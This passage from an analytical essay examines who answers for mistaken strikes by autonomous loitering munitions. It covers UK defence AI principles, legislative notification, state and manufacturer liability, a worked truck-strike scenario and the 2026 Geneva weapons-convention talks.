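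The UK Ministry of Defence comes closer to providing one. Under the responsibility principle in its *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), officers should accept accountability only if their control matches the risks. This is the closest of these official policies to the launch rule. The ministry also wants someone to own the risk of each component, which can extend responsibility to the companies that build or combine the parts.

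This may give little protection to an officer under pressure. If a major declines to accept the munitions on the eve of an offensive, headquarters may find another major who will. The UK Ministry of Defence's later directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), reserves "must" for requirements and uses "should" for recommended good practice. If "should" is equally weak in the 2022 principle, that principle recommends good practice without giving officers a right. The ministry also describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished.

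Each major organisation in the ministry has since appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers oversee compliance with the ethical principles. Their oversight may leave a commander better informed about a weapon, but it doesn't give the commander more power over a particular launch.

### Telling the legislature

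All these officers answer to people inside the same organisation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposes involving elected politicians too. The paper concerns offensive cyber weapons that act without human approval of each attack, but its proposal could also apply to munitions. A government would have to notify a legislative committee with security clearance within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon. The notice would confirm that officials had identified the responsible command and assessed proportionality, and would describe the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects.

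A false notice is easy to write, so the committee could also question the technical staff in private. It could ask whether they had really examined the authorisation and what they had considered. Staff would find it harder to keep a false story consistent over several rounds of questions, though there appears to be no direct test of this.

The paper compares oversight bodies in six democracies and finds that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The possible exception is the United States, where the intelligence committees could be notified only of covert action, so probably not of a launch by an army unit. Laws that give a committee access to secrets often exclude particular operations. In Britain, the committee may examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is no longer under way. In Australia, the law excludes past, current and proposed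 operations. The paper prefers Canada's approach, in which a minister can block a review that would harm an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does.

American law has a faster rule for sensitive military operations, which the Pentagon must report to Congress's defence committees within 48 hours. This category centres on killing or capturing specific people. Loitering munitions sent against a type of vehicle are almost the opposite case, because nobody has chosen a specific target.

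Notification creates a duty to answer to somebody outside the armed forces, but it comes too late to give anyone control. The munitions fly for six hours, so the truck could have been destroyed more than two days before the committee heard of the launch. If the army launched munitions daily, the notices would also arrive faster than politicians could read them. It would make more sense to notify the committee when the army first clears the munitions for a campaign, while their limits can still change. Even then, politicians may neglect oversight. The paper cites an argument by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz that legislators prefer to wait for complaints because active inspection takes a lot of time and effort, but the families of foreign truck drivers are badly placed to complain to them.

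### Making states and manufacturers pay

Those families might do better with a claim for money against the state. A state is responsible under international law for the conduct of its own organs, including its army, so it does not matter whether a soldier or a munition selected the truck. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* makes the same point about cyber commands. The stricter test of "effective control", which lawyers sometimes apply instead, is for groups outside the state.

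The family must prove attribution and also show that the attack was unlawful. If it was a lawful accident, they would need something like Crootof's war torts.

A manufacturer has more direct control over the design. Civilian law is already adapting to products that learn. Blycha and colleagues note that under the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective consider its ability to keep learning after sale. So the maker of Matthias's lift could no longer assume it was safe from claims merely because the lift had changed its own settings.

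Weapons makers have much stronger protection, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many claims about faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Four years later, in *Koohi v. United States*, families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and the makers of the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims, holding that the law barred claims arising from combat, including those against the manufacturers.

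Some of this protection is reasonable, since a company that builds what an army ordered doesn't decide where the army uses it. The duty to disclose is also worth keeping, because a company that hides a fault should lose its protection. But under the combat rule, a court can dismiss a family's claim before anyone examines what the company knew. Legislators could make an exception to that rule for concealed defects, which would give manufacturers a reason to report faults without making them pay for every battlefield mistake.

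### What each proposal supplies

Proposals that give the commander knowledge or control tend to have weak penalties, while those with penalties mostly take effect after the launch. An army would therefore need to combine the two kinds.

| Proposal | Knowledge before launch | Control over the launch | Who has to answer | Consequences for people at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's definition of control | Yes | Yes, unless headquarters overrules the commander | Commanders at every level | Discipline or prosecution, though convictions would be difficult |
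| Advance control directive | Yes, if the rehearsals are realistic | Yes, within what people can plan for | Whoever signs, and their superiors | None specified |
| Machine-checked orders and records | Little | Strong for area and time, weak for target type | The officer named in the register | Evidence only |
| Acquisition accountability | Indirectly, through better tests and training | No | Officials who certify the weapon | Prosecution, if negligence is enough |
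| Australia's Accountable Officers | Yes, for the next Accountable Officer | Partly | A named official at each stage | None specified |
| UK responsibility principle | Yes | A reason to decline, but perhaps not a right | The officer who accepts the system | None specified |
| Notice to a legislature | No | No | The government | Political embarrassment |
| State liability | No | No | The state | Money, perhaps from the national treasury |
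| Manufacturer liability | Only if it encourages disclosure | No | The company | Money, if courts allow the claim |

### The truck case with better rules

Suppose an army adopts the most useful parts of these proposals. The munitions arrive with a one-page certificate that names the officials who signed it. In trials over dry farmland in daylight, the munitions passed 3,000 civilian vehicles without attacking any. This result supports, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate no higher than one in 1,000. The officials state that they ran no trials in rain.

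Headquarters wants to search 100 square kilometres of busy farmland for five launchers, which at that rate could mean two wrong attacks. Under the new rules, the commander may narrow the task, postpone it or refuse it, and headquarters can overrule the commander only in writing and under its own name. The commander narrows the search to the five small boxes from the earlier example, which lowers the expected number of wrong attacks to at most 0.2. Because the launchers threaten planes full of evacuees, the commander accepts that risk and launches the munitions, one of which kills a truck driver.

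The commander answers for using the munitions within the certified limits, and the officials for whether those limits were correct. Safety investigators separately look for the cause of an accident. Britain's Defence Accident Investigation Branch already conducts such no-blame investigations, which may cover accidents related to AI. The table shows who would be to blame for each cause the investigators might find.

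| What the investigators find | Who is to blame for the death | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The munitions worked as certified, and this was one of their rare mistakes | Nobody, because the launch was justified | The commander explains the decision to superiors, and the army explains it to the family |
| It was raining, the rain caused the mistake, and the mission could have waited | The commander | The commander |
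| Headquarters had insisted in writing on the full 100 square kilometres without a good reason | The officer who overruled the commander | That officer |
| The test office had run only 300 encounters and reported 3,000 | The officials who knew or should have checked | The officials who signed the certificate |
| The manufacturer knew of a fault and hid it | The people who hid it | The company, and the officials, who must explain why they missed it |
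| Careful trials had missed a fault that nobody could reasonably have found | Nobody | The officials explain their trials, and the state can compensate the family |

The false report matters because 300 encounters without a mistake only support a claim that the error rate is at most one in 100, which is ten times the rate stated on the certificate. The commander would have thought they were accepting at most 0.2 expected wrong attacks, when the evidence allowed for as many as two. Under the old arrangement, only the commander's name would have been on the launch order.

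In two of the six cases, nobody is to blame for the death, and more paperwork would not change that. Even a careful trial can mislead by chance. Munitions with a true error rate of one in 500 would complete a trial of 3,000 encounters without a mistake about once in 400 trials. Munitions that perform exactly as certified will also kill people by mistake if armies use them often enough. At 0.2 wrong attacks per mission, 50 justified missions would lead to about ten wrong attacks for which nobody is to blame.

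The commander is still responsible for each decision to launch, and would deserve credit if the missions saved the evacuees. But ten such deaths would give the army reason to ask whether each mission had been worth the risk, since a commander who judges launches one at a time may never see the total number of deaths.

### What states have agreed

No treaty requires an army to work this way. In 2019, the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed guiding principles. As Blycha and colleagues summarise two of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions about using weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines, and the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.

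Under the first of these principles, a person must answer to a court because a machine can't. But that person may not have been able to foresee or control what the machine did. As with NATO's similar principle, an army could claim to comply merely by naming an officer.

The UN expert group's draft of December 2025 comes closer to the launch rule because it would require users to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects. But the draft is not law, and governments disagree about whether any such text should become law.

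States met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. During the meeting, the ICRC urged them in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

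The campaign group Stop Killer Robots ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

On 21 November, the conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the decision a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the decision as diluted.

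Some of these reforms depend less on their legal form than others. Any army could give its commanders test limits and a right to refuse without waiting for a treaty. But if it dropped the right to refuse in the middle of a war, other states could not hold it to a voluntary promise. A protocol would give them legal grounds to object, though only against states that had joined it, and the United States and Russia could stay out.
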